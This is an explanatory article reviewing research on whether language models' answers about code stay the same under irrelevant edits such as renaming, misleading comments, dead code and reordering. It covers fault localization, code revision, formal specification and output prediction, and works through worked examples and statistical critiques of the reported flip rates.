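# Do Language Models Tell Irrelevant Surface Features of Code from Relevant Ones?

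## What makes a feature of code irrelevant, and how models read code

Large language models learn to predict the next piece of a text, and a good part of the text they learn from is source code. Programmers use these models to explain programs, predict what programs return, and find and repair faults. Some parts of a source file determine what the program does, but a programmer can usually change its names, comments, spacing and order of functions without affecting the program's behaviour. These are called surface features. Researchers have been testing whether a model's answers stay the same when only surface features change, and whether they change when the program's behaviour does. Code suits such tests better than ordinary prose because whether an edit changed what a program does is a matter of fact.

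Here is a short Python function, `count_even`, together with a helper that it calls.

```python
def is_even(n):
    return n % 2 == 0

def count_even(numbers):
    count = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if is_even(n):
            count += 1
    return count
```

Given the list [3, 4, 6, 8], it returns 3. Four edits leave that result alone, and the result for every other list too. Rename the variable `count` to `largest`. Add a comment that wrongly describes the function as returning the largest even number. Insert some dead code, meaning code that never runs or whose results nothing uses. Move the helper below the function that calls it, which Python permits. With all four in place the file looks like this:

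```python
def count_even(numbers):
    # Returns the largest even number in the list.
    largest = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if is_even(n):
            largest += 1
    if False:
        largest = max(numbers)
    return largest

def is_even(n):
    return n % 2 == 0
```

A hurried human reader might well answer 8, but Python still returns 3. If we instead change one token in the first version's helper, `==` to `!=`, the text is almost the same and still suggests a count of even numbers, but the function now counts the odd ones and returns 1.

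### Edits that keep the meaning and edits that change it

Renaming, commenting, adding dead code and reordering are semantics-preserving edits. An edit T to a program P is semantics-preserving when P and T(P) give the same result on every input. The result has to include more than the returned value. *A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) requires that both versions return the same value or raise the same exception, that they have the same effects outside the program, and that both halt or neither does. Swapping `==` for `!=` is a meaning-changing edit because it alters the behaviour on at least some inputs.

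No algorithm can decide whether any two arbitrary programs are equivalent, so researchers choose edits that should preserve behavior by construction and then run tests. Mahmud and colleagues applied each of 14 edits wherever it fitted in three Python projects, whose test suites contain between 10,060 and 19,917 tests. No test's outcome changed. They acknowledge that this does not prove equivalence, because tests exercise only part of what a program can do.

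The definition must also specify how much code counts as the program. Renaming `count` is safe because no code outside the function can refer to it, but renaming the function itself, `count_even`, breaks every caller that isn't updated to match. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study on Capability of Large Language Models*, list reordering a function's parameters as an edit that preserves behavior, which is true only if the arguments in every call are reordered to match.

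A model that answers questions about code's behaviour should therefore meet two requirements. Invariance means that its answer stays the same after a semantics-preserving edit, and sensitivity means that its answer changes when the correct answer does. Either is easy to satisfy alone, since a model that always replies "3" is invariant and one that replies with random numbers changes its answer after almost any edit. Meeting either requirement also doesn't make a model accurate, because it can miscount a list in the same way before and after an edit. It is therefore useful to measure a flip rate, the share of initially correct answers that become wrong after a semantics-preserving edit.

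Nguyen and colleagues scored models on both requirements. Their robustness score is the average similarity between a model's answers before and after a meaning-preserving edit. Their sensitivity score is one minus the same average for meaning-changing edits. When they asked four models to summarize code, robustness was about 0.9 but sensitivity was only about 0.1, because the summaries hardly changed after either kind of edit. In one case, the researchers negated both conditions in a function that tests for prime numbers, so that it returned false for every number from 2 upwards, and Code Llama still described it as a test for primes.

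These scores compare two summaries by the angle between vectors that represent their meaning, and that angle may barely change when "odd" replaces "even". The sensitivity score has a different problem on output prediction, the task of stating what a program returns without running it. Given the list [1, 2], `count_even` returns 1 both before and after the swap to `!=`, so a model that repeats its answer is right but gets a lower score. The requirement above therefore refers to a change in the correct answer rather than in the program.

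Making a model more invariant can make it less sensitive to changes that matter. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) examined a handwritten-digit classifier with a guarantee that, for 87% of test images, no change below a set size could shift its correct answer. They altered digits by hand, staying within that size, until people read a different digit, and the classifier's answer matched theirs on only 12% of the altered images. The guarantee was based on the size of a change, which is a poor measure of whether the meaning has changed. Size would be an even worse measure for code, where `!=` is one token and the four harmless edits touch most of the file. But code, unlike images, allows rules such as "rename this local variable consistently", which identify harmless changes without measuring their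 size. Tramèr and colleagues also observe that where every permitted change really does keep the right answer, too much sensitivity and too much invariance are separate failures, and fixing one need not cause the other.

### Relevance depends on the question

Whether a name matters depends on the question. The name `count_even` cannot affect what the function returns, but it is evidence of what the function is for, and often the best in the file.

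Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, treat structure and names as two channels through which code carries meaning. They replaced the informative names in a set of realistic Python classes and asked models to summarize the code. GPT-4o graded the summaries on a scale up to 100, and the score for its own class summaries fell from 87.3 to 58.7. It recognized one class as the game Minesweeper when the names were intact, but described updates to a grid line by line when they were replaced. The score fell much less on solutions to programming contests, from 73.4 to 70.1. Variable names in those solutions have a median length of about two characters, compared with about eight in the classes, so replacing them removed less information.

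Not all of that fall seems to be the model's fault, because the edit removed real information about the code's purpose. A human reader would do worse too, though a good one might recognise Minesweeper from the counting of neighbouring cells. The same fall in output prediction, however, would be a defect in the model.

Fault localization, the task of naming the line that makes a program wrong, falls between the two, because a program is wrong only relative to what someone wanted it to do. In the version of `count_even` with `!=`, the names add nothing a model needs if a failing test or a bug report states the intended behaviour. But if the model sees only the code, the name `count_even` is the only sign that counting odd numbers is a mistake. An experiment that renames everything and then asks for the bug therefore has to supply the intended behaviour some other way, because otherwise the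 renaming also changes the question.

### Irrelevant, spurious, or merely fallible

Papers in this field often use "spurious" for any feature the writer thinks a model should ignore. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) criticizes the frequent use of the notion without a formal definition. The word has at least three different meanings.

Whether a feature of code is semantically irrelevant depends on the program and the task, not on any dataset. The name `largest`, for example, has no effect on what the function returns.

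A spurious feature correlates with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it, so the correlation can fail elsewhere. *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection* (Rahman, Ceka and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from detectors that label functions as vulnerable or safe. A C function with a memory leak used the names `s`, `nbits` and `inverse`, and CodeBERT, a transformer trained on code, gave it a 0.95 probability of being vulnerable. When the researchers replaced those names with `out1`, `dst0` and `out0`, which the model associated with safe functions, the probability dropped to 0.23, even though the leak was still there.

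An irrelevant feature need not be spurious, since a name may appear equally often in vulnerable and safe code. A spurious feature can also be relevant. For example, a call that frees memory affects whether a program leaks memory, but it may also correlate with the label "vulnerable" for reasons unrelated to leaks. If the same call is in a block that never runs, it is irrelevant, but the correlation remains.

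Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, drew a related distinction for ordinary text using two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the right label would change if the feature took another value. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example without it would produce the label. A director's name in a film review scores low on both. The word "not" has low sufficiency because it rarely settles a label alone, but high necessity because removing it often changes the label. Joshi and colleagues count both features as spurious, but a model should be invariant only to the director's name. In the running example, `==` resembles "not" because it doesn't determine by itself what the function returns, but a model needs it to work that out.

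Other cues usually help but sometimes mislead. Names are one example, because programmers mostly choose them to describe what the code does. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2022) showed both effects on the task of guessing a function's name from its body. Renaming the variable `arr` to `f` changed a correct guess of "sort" to "open", presumably because `f` so often stands for a file in functions called "open". But replacing every identifier (a name chosen by the programmer) with a placeholder such as `VAR_0` lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 13.26% for Java and 30.18% for Python. For that task, a model should therefore use names as evidence rather than ignore them, and follow the code where the two conflict. In output prediction, the code determines the correct answer, so a misleading name should not change the model's prediction.

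### What a transformer receives

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, never sees a program as a programmer or a compiler does. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are frequent character sequences learned from a large corpus. Li, Deng and Nie (2025), in *TokDrift*, compare these with the tokens of a programming language. To a compiler, `x+1` is always a name, an operator and a number, with or without spaces. A model's tokenizer splits `.factorial` into ".factor" and "ial", but if someone types a space after the dot, it yields the dot and then " factorial" as one piece. In their example that space, which means nothing to the program, turned a wrong translation into a correct one. Across all their respacing and recasing rules, the best model they tested, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, went from right to wrong or from wrong to right on 6.09% of the affected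 inputs. (Li and colleagues call this figure sensitivity. In the terms above it is a failure of invariance.)

Each token then becomes a vector, a long list of numbers. The model also needs the token's position. In the version that *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes, a second vector provides it, while many recent models add it during the attention step. Either way, adding a comment at the top of a file shifts every token below it, and swapping two functions changes the position of nearly every token in both.

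From there the vector at each position passes through a stack of layers. Attention is the operation by which a layer brings in information from other tokens. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lay it out, each of several attention heads computes for position i a weighted sum

Σ aᵢⱼ xⱼ W, taken over all positions j ≤ i,

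where xⱼ is the current vector at position j, W is a learned matrix, and the weights aᵢⱼ are positive and add up to one. The weights come from a comparison between what position i looks for and what position j offers, and training shapes both sides of it.

The condition j ≤ i is called causal masking, and it means that a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this the standard design of the GPT, Gemini and Claude families, though the evidence for some of them is indirect because their makers don't publish the architecture. With masking, the order of code can affect the model's vectors even when it doesn't change what the program does. In the first version of the example, the vectors inside `count_even` can incorporate what `is_even` does, but after the swap they can't, because the helper comes later.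 Only the tokens that follow both functions, including those of the model's answer, can draw on all of the code in both.

The effect appears even within one statement. In an assignment such as `best = max(best, x)`, the variable comes before the expression that reveals its role. In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) trained probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal states) to detect a variable's role, such as accumulating a total or holding the best value so far. They then compared programs with versions edited to remove the role. In one of the layers they examined, the probes distinguished the two in 50–59% of pairs when reading the state at the variable's own token, compared with 50% for guessing. When reading the state at the end of the statement, they distinguished them in 79–92% of pairs.

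Each layer adds its output to the vector already at each position. This running sum is called the residual stream, a view of transformers that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Within a layer, attention adds its result, then a small feedforward network adds another. After the last layer, the model converts the sum at the final position into probabilities for the next token. The vector for the word `largest` is therefore a starting term in the sum at its position, and nothing in the design removes it. A later layer may learn to cancel or ignore it, but only if doing so helped during training.

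A compiler starts from the same characters but removes most surface features early. It drops comments and most spacing as it splits the text into tokens. It then builds a tree of the program's structure and ties each name to its declaration, so `count` and `largest` become two labels for the same storage slot. It often deletes the `if False` block too. By the time it analyses the program, three of the four edits have left almost no trace, and the order of the two functions doesn't affect what it computes about either. A compiler is built to ignore these features, but a model has to learn to do so from examples in which names and comments are usually accurate, so learning to disregard them helps it little.

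### What edits, probes and interventions can establish

If a semantics-preserving edit reliably changes a model's answers, the answers depend on something the edit touched. One run before and one after the edit can't show that the change is reliable, because models often sample their output at random and can give different answers to identical input. Mahmud and colleagues ran each agent 20 times on the untouched repository and once on each of 20 edited versions, then compared success rates. Even a reliable change doesn't show which part of the edit caused it. A new name may split into more tokens and shift everything after it, so an effect of renaming may not come from the name's meaning.

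A null result is even weaker evidence. When Rahman and colleagues gave variables random names, CodeBERT's F1 score on one dataset stayed at 0.61. When they used the five names most typical of the opposite label, it fell to 0.52. Someone who had tried only random names would have concluded that names made no difference.

Probes show that information is present in a model. In the study of variable roles, probes on five models ranked variables that had a role above variables that lacked it with an average precision of 0.90, where an uninformative score gives 0.50. Giving the variable a neutral name lowered their score on a similar measure by at most 1.7 percentage points, so they did not rely only on its name, though the test left other names and comments unchanged. But when an edit removed the role, the probes still classified 68–71% of the edited programs as having it, so they had picked up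 much that merely accompanies the behaviour as well as the behaviour itself.

Even a faultless probe does not show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, treats this as a main limitation of the method. Later layers may never use the information, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, and a powerful enough probe can score well by exploiting noise. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends probes only as a source of hypotheses for other methods to confirm.

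To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers have to change its internal state and see how the answer changes. They can delete a direction from the residual stream, add one, or copy in a state from another run (activation patching). These interventions can be unreliable. According to *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024), earlier work found that a deletion may leave the property recoverable, or may harm performance by changing other properties that correlate with it.

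Vasson and colleagues ran into something like the latter. While three Gemma models wrote programs, they removed from the models directions that seemed to encode variable roles. The role vanished from the code in 244 of 387 cases, but only 21 of those 244 programs passed their tests. Removing these directions produced working programs without the role more often than removing random directions did, by 1.3 to 3.7 percentage points depending on the model, but the 95% interval for the difference included zero for all three models. The models clearly carry information about what variables do, but the experiment could not separate the effect of removing that information from the effect of breaking the model.

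## Finding faults and revising code after irrelevant edits

Fault localization is a convenient test of invariance because an irrelevant edit leaves the fault in place. In the largest test of this kind, *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to find faults, then asked again after editing the programs. The models missed 78% of the faults they had found the first time. That figure doesn't directly measure the effect of the edits, because the models would have missed some of those faults even if the researchers had asked again without editing the programs. The researchers posted the study in April 2025 and presented a revised version at ICST, a software-testing conference, in May 2026.

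### How the fault-localization test worked

Haroon and colleagues started with 637 Python and 670 Java programs, each at least 50 lines long and with a plain-English description of what it should do. A test that uses misleading names needs such a description to establish the intended behaviour. They injected new faults into the programs rather than use well-known collections of real bugs, such as Defects4J, because models have probably seen those bugs in training.

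Each fault was on a single line and was one of four types: a loop range that is off by one, a swapped arithmetic operator such as `a - b` for `a + b`, a swapped Boolean operator, or a return statement in the wrong place. A script put faults into each quarter of the file. A model then received the faulty program and its description and had to give the number of the faulty line. Its answer counted as correct only if it matched the line number the script had recorded.

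Some descriptions are too vague to show that a given line is wrong. To remove those cases, the researchers kept a task only if at least one of the ten models solved it. This filter is weak because one correct answer from ten models may be a lucky guess, and it probably keeps many tasks that a given model solves only occasionally.

The models, all released in 2024 or 2025, ranged from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even after the filter, most of them missed most of the faults. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 71% of the swapped Boolean operators in Java but 32% in Python, and Qwen2.5-Coder found 10% in Java and 13% in Python. Average accuracy was about 27% in Python and 25% in Java, with every model and fault type weighted equally.

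For each fault that a model found, the researchers edited the program and asked the same model again, without any record of its earlier answer. They added dead code, misleading comments or misleading variable names or, in Java only, reordered the functions. They also combined misleading comments with misleading names, with and without dead code. They varied where the edits went and made as many as eight of one kind in a program. A script made the edits through the program's syntax tree and tracked where the faulty line moved.

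Each model wrote the misleading comments, names and dead code used to test it. The models therefore faced different distractions, and more capable models may have written more convincing ones, so the study is better evidence about the effects of such edits than about which model resists them best. The study produced 750,013 fault-localization tasks, but these are far from independent because they all come from the same 1,307 programs.

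The first version of the study, which tested nine models on about 575,000 tasks, reported a loss of 81% rather than 78%. In the revised version, models still found 29.02% of the faults they had found before when misleading names were added, 25.63% when misleading comments were added and 20.38% when dead code was added. When Java functions were reordered, they missed 83%. As the number of edits rose from one to eight, success fell from 42.88% to 29.34% in Python and from 15.82% to 8.57% in Java. Haroon and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning about code is tied to features unrelated to its meaning.

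One of their examples suggests how dead code might cause this. In a program that simulates a car, the injected fault was an extra `- 1` in the line that updates the car's vertical position. The researchers added an unreachable block containing a function for debugging sensor values, and the model blamed a logging call inside that block. It could not have made this mistake on the original program, which did not contain that line. The researchers give only this example, so we don't know how often models blamed an inserted line.

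Their main illustration is less convincing. It uses the N-queens puzzle, where the task is to find every way to place N queens on an N×N board so that none attacks another. The researchers introduced a fault by shortening a loop that checks one diagonal, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found it. After they renamed the main function to `howManyQueens` and the variable `board` to `final_result`, and added a misleading comment, the model instead identified the line `result.append(list())` as the fault.

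The two programs as printed differ by more than these edits. The original has a loop that checks the other diagonal, but the edited version lacks it and so accepts boards on which queens attack each other. The line that the model blamed appends an empty list where the puzzle calls for a finished board, which is a second fault unless code omitted from the printed version fills the list in afterwards. The original listing also has a comment pointing out the injected fault. These problems may come from carelessness in preparing the figures rather than the experiment, but the printed example can't show that irrelevant edits misled the model.

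### How many failures need no edit

Suppose a model has probability p of finding a particular fault each time someone asks. Because of random sampling, p can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and it differs from fault to fault. Over many faults, the model finds a share E[p], the average of p, on the first attempt. It finds a given fault twice in a row with probability p², so it finds a share E[p²] on both attempts. Of the faults it found the first time, the share it should find again is therefore

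E[p²] / E[p].

If p is 0.3 for every fault, this comes to 0.09 / 0.3, or 0.3. The model then fails on 70% of its earlier successes although nobody has touched the code. If p varies, the result can be very different:

| Probability of finding each fault | Found at first | Found again, no edit | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 for every fault | 30% | 30% | 70% |
| 0.5 for half of them, 0.1 for the rest | 30% | 43% | 57% |
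| 0.9 for a fifth of them, 0.15 for the rest | 30% | 60% | 40% |
| 1 for three in ten, 0 for the rest | 30% | 100% | 0% |

Accuracy is the same in every row, but the share that comes from faults the model finds reliably differs. A researcher who retests only the successes includes lucky answers along with reliable ones, and the model may not repeat the lucky ones. The remedy is to rerun the unedited programs too and compare the two retests. Haroon and colleagues report neither such a rerun nor the sampling temperature, which controls how much chance affects the model's choice of each token.

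Their figures still allow a rough check. The expression above equals E[p] + Var(p) / E[p], where Var(p) is the variance of p, so it can never be smaller than E[p]. Repetition alone should therefore not push success on the retest below the models' original accuracy. For Java, that accuracy averages between 23% and 28% over the ten models, depending on the type of fault. After a single edit, the models found again only 15.82% of the faults they had found before. If both averages cover a similar mix of programs, chance can't explain all of the Java loss, and the edits caused some of it.

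In Python, the corresponding accuracy is between 23% and 29%, and success after one edit was 42.88%. This success rate is well above the minimum, so the selection effect could account for the entire loss after one edit. The figures by type of edit, which combine the two languages, are mixed. Success after misleading names or comments is about what repetition alone could produce, but success after dead code is a few points lower.

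The effect of additional edits suggests the same thing. In Python, each edit after the first lowered the success rate by 1.93 percentage points on average. The first apparently lowered it by 57, but the researchers had started with successes only, which set the initial rate at 100%. Extending the later trend back to zero edits gives about 45% instead. Either the first edit did about thirty times as much damage as each later one, or much of the initial loss had little to do with the edit. The decline from one edit to eight is better evidence, because the selection affects both rates equally.

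If the researchers set the temperature to zero, models would mostly repeat their answers to an identical prompt and the selection effect would nearly disappear. The flips would then be real failures of invariance. They still wouldn't show that the content of a misleading comment mattered, since any small change to the prompt might change a close decision. The researchers could test that by comparing misleading comments with neutral ones of the same length in the same places.

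Inserting dead code can also change the correct answer. If someone adds two lines of it above a fault on line 140, the program behaves as before, but the fault is now on line 142. A model that recognizes the faulty statement and still answers 140 has failed at counting rather than at understanding the program. The programs in the tests averaged 250 lines, and Haroon and colleagues do not state whether their prompts included line numbers. Their released data files store each program as plain text and the number of the faulty line in a separate field, but a script could have added line numbers when it built the prompt.

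In the first version of the study, the reasoning model QwQ sometimes gave a line number beyond the end of the file, which the researchers attributed to overthinking. This makes miscounting more plausible, because a model that could read line numbers in its input would be unlikely to make that error. The ranking of the edits also fits miscounting. Renaming, which moves no lines, did the least harm, and dead code, which adds lines, did more. But distraction would explain the same ranking. The researchers could have distinguished the two explanations by asking the models to quote the faulty line instead of giving its number.

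### Revising code after a review

Pirouzkhah, Serbout and Bacchelli (2026), in *Consistent or Sensitive?*, chose a task that requires no line numbers. In code review, one programmer comments on another's code and the author revises it. In automated code revision, a model receives the code and the comment and writes the new version. In one example, a reviewer asks for a check that `userProfile` is not null before the method saves it. The researchers then wrap the body of the method in a block that catches any exception and immediately rethrows it. The method behaves as before and still needs the same check.

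The researchers used 2,032 reviews of Java methods from GitHub projects, with markers around the passage each reviewer was commenting on. For each review, at least one of five tools had exactly reproduced the developer's revision. Two of the tools, T5-small and a version of LLaMA-7B, were small models trained for this task. The others were the general models LLaMA 3.3 70B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek V3. The researchers applied nine kinds of edit to the methods, one at a time, to produce more than 10,000 variants. They made the same edit to the developer's revision and counted a tool as successful if its output exactly matched this edited revision. When they renamed a variable, they also changed its name in the reviewer's comment.

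The table gives the percentage of earlier successes that each tool lost after seven of the nine edits.

| Edit | T5-small | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA 3.3 70B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negate the condition and swap the "if" and "else" branches | 33.3 | 45.2 | 20.4 | 40.9 | 30.1 |
| Copy each variable and use the copy from then on | 33.1 | 24.5 | 24.5 | 27.6 | 38.0 |
| Store a result in a new variable before returning it | 33.3 | 31.3 | 11.1 | 20.2 | 19.2 |
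| Insert an exception that never occurs | 14.7 | 21.2 | 7.5 | 9.7 | 22.7 |
| Wrap the method in a block that rethrows exceptions | 11.0 | 22.7 | 6.0 | 11.8 | 15.6 |
| Exchange variable names with each other | 13.4 | 15.3 | 13.9 | 19.9 | 17.1 |
| Give variables random names | 16.8 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 15.0 | 11.6 |

(Pirouzkhah and colleagues present nearly the same figures in two places, once as results on the 464 reviews that every tool had handled correctly and once as results on each tool's own successes. It is unclear which is right.)

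For every tool, the inserted exception did less damage than swapping the branches. In the fault-localization study, by contrast, dead code did more damage than misleading names or comments. The studies used different models, and the dead code inserted here was much simpler. But the answers here contain no line numbers for inserted code to change, so the contrast gives some support to the suspicion that miscounting lines inflated the measured harm from dead code in the earlier study.

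Exchanging variable names harmed four of the five tools more than replacing the names with random letters. Misleading names also did more harm than random ones in Rahman and colleagues' test of a vulnerability detector. Both kinds of name remove a clue about what a variable is for, but misleading names also supply a false one. The comparison across the five tools isn't perfectly matched, because names can be exchanged only in methods with at least two variables.

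Pirouzkhah and colleagues partly controlled for variation between runs. They set the temperature to 0.2 for all the tools except T5-small, and they counted a tool as successful if at least one of ten attempts was correct, both before and after the edit. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of ten succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. For p = 0.3 this is about 97%, so a retest on unedited code would fail only about 3% of the time, instead of the 70% expected with a single attempt. This helps less with tasks that a tool rarely gets right. For p = 0.05, the chance of at least one success is 40%, so the tool would fail on 60% of retests.

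The researchers don't report an unedited rerun among these controls, but one result in their table can partly substitute for it. LLaMA 3.3 70B lost only 6.0% of its successes when they wrapped the method in a block that rethrows exceptions. Unless the wrapping helped, repetition alone can hardly have caused a much larger loss on those methods. The 20.4% it lost after the branch swap must then come mostly from the edit, or from methods with branches being harder to revise consistently. The gap is even wider for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which lost 9.7% with the inserted exception and 40.9% with the swap. These gaps are stronger evidence that an irrelevant edit changed a model's performance than the much larger 78% from fault localization.

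However, a tool that makes the requested change fails the exact-match test if it also removes the unnecessary variable that the researchers added before a return statement. Pirouzkhah and colleagues therefore also checked whether a revision contained every change the developer had made, even if it changed other things too. By that measure, T5-small lost only 4.0% of its successes after the variable was added, instead of 33.3%, and LLaMA 3.3 70B lost 2.0% instead of 11.1%. Most of the exact-match failures caused by the variable were due to extra changes, some of which may have been improvements. The branch swap looks more harmful, since GPT-3.5 Turbo still lost 25.8% of its successes under the looser measure.

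The researchers also fitted a statistical model to 33,122 results to see which edits did the most harm. An edit entirely inside the passage the reviewer had marked roughly halved the odds of an exact match compared with an edit before the passage, although only 137 variants were of this kind. Smaller edits and edits farther from the passage did less harm. The length of the edited method made no clear difference. These properties explain only about 6% of the variation in outcomes. Adding the tool and the kind of edit raises this to 22%, which leaves most of the variation unexplained.

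Pointing tools back to the relevant passage mostly didn't help, though it ought to if they fail because an edit draws them away from it. Repeating the passage in the reviewer's comment raised the average rate of exact matches for DeepSeek V3 by 3.3 percentage points but lowered it for T5-small by 16.3. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the rate for LLaMA 3.3 70B by 3.0 points and lowered it for GPT-3.5 Turbo by 11.1. Placing the reviewer's comment directly in the code was worse, lowering GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate by 28.8 points, though some of that drop could come from outputs that kept the inserted comment and therefore didn't match.

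### Writing formal specifications

A formal specification states in a precise language what a program guarantees. For `count_even`, one guarantee is that the result is never negative and never exceeds the length of the list. A verifier tries to prove that this holds for every permitted input, rather than only for a few tests. Writing a specification therefore requires reasoning about all the ways a program can run. If the program has a loop, it usually also requires an invariant, a condition that remains true on every pass.

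Le-Cong, Le and Murray (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?*, built FormalBench, a benchmark that tests whether models can write formal specifications for programs. They started with 966 short, model-generated Java programs, discarded those that failed their tests, and checked the rest by hand, which left 700. Models had to annotate each program in JML, a specification language for Java. The verification tool OpenJML then tried to prove that the program met its specification. Rejections and inconclusive results both counted as failures. Since a trivial specification can also pass, the researchers measured completeness separately by injecting faults into the program and counting how many violated the specification.

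To test invariance, Le-Cong and colleagues applied 18 kinds of semantics-preserving edit, such as renaming a variable or turning a switch statement into a series of if statements. From the 6,219 variants, they selected 1,794 that they considered natural and gave them to three models. The flip rate was 27.2% for DeepSeek-V3, 29.2% for GPT-4o and 39.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers take this as a sign that the models depend on patterns of syntax rather than on what programs mean.

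The overall success rates changed much less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 10.0% to 8.3%, DeepSeek-V3 from 9.3% to 7.8% and GPT-4o from 11.9% to 10.9%. These figures fit the flip rates only if the models also succeeded on edited versions of programs they had failed on before. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, losing 39.2% of an initial 10.0% would leave about 6.1%. Its actual rate was 8.3%, so roughly 2.2 percentage points came from new successes. The same calculation for all three models, which assumes that the two rates cover the same mix of programs, gives between four and seven new successes for every ten lost.

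Random variation alone would produce as many losses as gains on average. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a success followed by a failure has the same probability, p(1 − p), as a failure followed by a success. The excess of losses over gains is therefore a better guide to the net harm of the edits than the flip rate. It is 1.0 to 1.7 percentage points, or about 8% to 17% of the original successes. The remaining flips could be due to chance, or to edits making some programs easier and others harder, which would also be a failure of invariance.

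Only rerunning the models on the unedited programs could separate these possibilities. Le-Cong and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, so their results could vary considerably by chance, and they report no such rerun in the main text. They did measure success on all the edited programs. Haroon and colleagues retested only the faults that a model had already found, so they could count faults it missed after an edit but not faults it newly found.

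A proof can also be lost for reasons other than the model misreading the edited program. The most common failure across the benchmark was a syntax error in the specification, such as a misspelled JML token, and a model may make such an error on one attempt and not on the next. When the researchers returned the error with some guidance and an example, models repaired 53.7% of the syntax errors in the first round. Restructuring a program may also make the same correct specification harder for OpenJML to prove, in which case the verifier, rather than the model, is sensitive to the edit.

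## Predicting what a program outputs after names and structure are disguised

Miscounted line numbers, exact-match scoring and a verifier's limits can all make an irrelevant edit look more harmful than it is. Output prediction avoids these problems because a semantics-preserving edit doesn't change the correct answer, and researchers get that answer by running the code. They don't need a description of the program's purpose or a judge to grade the reply.

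Names and comments don't affect a program's output, except in rare cases such as a program that prints its own variable names. But they can make the output easier to predict. Someone who sees `count_even` and the list [3, 4, 6, 8] can count the even numbers without following the loop, and will be right if the name is accurate. A model that does worse after a renaming may have been taking this shortcut. It may instead have trouble keeping track of the new names, or it may have seen the original program and its output in training. Researchers have to compare several kinds of new names to separate these explanations.

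### Four ways of renaming

Le and colleagues treat structure and names as two channels of meaning, and they tried four kinds of replacement names. Neutral names, such as `class1` or `var2`, show only what kind of thing is named. Ambiguous names are strings that are hard to tell apart by sight. Cross-domain names, such as `adrenaline_fd`, come from an unrelated field. Misleading names suggest the wrong behaviour, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers.

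They took their programs from ClassEval, a benchmark of realistic Python classes, and LiveCodeBench, which contains programming contest solutions. They kept only programs with many branches, which left 37 classes and 96 contest solutions. The models had to work through each program step by step before answering, and the researchers averaged the results of five runs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on a single attempt.

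| Model and benchmark | Original | Neutral | Ambiguous | Cross-domain | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ClassEval | 76.6 | 70.2 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B, ClassEval | 92.6 | 86.4 | 87.3 | 88.2 | 83.7 |
| DeepSeek V3, ClassEval | 90.0 | 85.5 | 69.3 | 89.8 | 88.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, ClassEval | 81.1 | 83.4 | 72.0 | 79.9 | 80.8 |
| GPT-4o, LiveCodeBench | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
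| Qwen3-Coder 480B, LiveCodeBench | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3, LiveCodeBench | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, LiveCodeBench | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

These figures compare average accuracy before and after the edit. This avoids a problem with flip rates, which count only the programs a model got right before the edit and so can overstate the loss when some of those answers were lucky.

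The losses vary widely. Llama 4 Maverick fell from 80.2% to 56.4% on the contest solutions with ambiguous names, while DeepSeek V3 fell only from 99.3% to 98.6% with neutral ones. Llama's loss is equivalent to about 23 of 96 programs, which is too many to attribute to chance. Llama still fell from 90.4% to 69.3% when the researchers counted a program as solved if any of three attempts was right.

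Many of the smaller differences mean little. One class out of 37 is 2.7 percentage points, so GPT-4o's fall from 76.6% to 70.2% with neutral names amounts to two or three classes. The number of contest solutions is also somewhat uncertain. Every LiveCodeBench percentage in this comparison matches a whole number divided by 147, truncated to one decimal place, which is unlikely for averages over five runs on 96 programs. If there were 147 items, Llama's correct answers fell from 118 to 83, and DeepSeek V3's from 146 to 145.

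Averaged over the four models, accuracy on the contest solutions fell by 3 points with misleading names, 7 with neutral ones, 9 with cross-domain ones and 14 with ambiguous ones, which are hard to tell apart. GPT-4o lost 0.6 points with misleading names and 14.2 with ambiguous ones. Ambiguous names also did the most damage on the classes. If the models were relying on what names mean, misleading names should have done the most damage, as they did with the vulnerability detector and most of the code-revision tools.

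Le and colleagues take the general fall in accuracy as evidence that models use names as cues to functionality. The order of the four schemes suggests that the largest losses come from copying errors instead. A model that traces a program step by step has to write out its variable names repeatedly. If those names are long and nearly identical, the model can easily copy the wrong one and carry the wrong value forward, as a person tracing the program by hand would. This is still a failure of invariance, but it doesn't show that the model had been guessing from the meaning of the original names. A useful control would be names that are long and meaningless but clearly different from one another.

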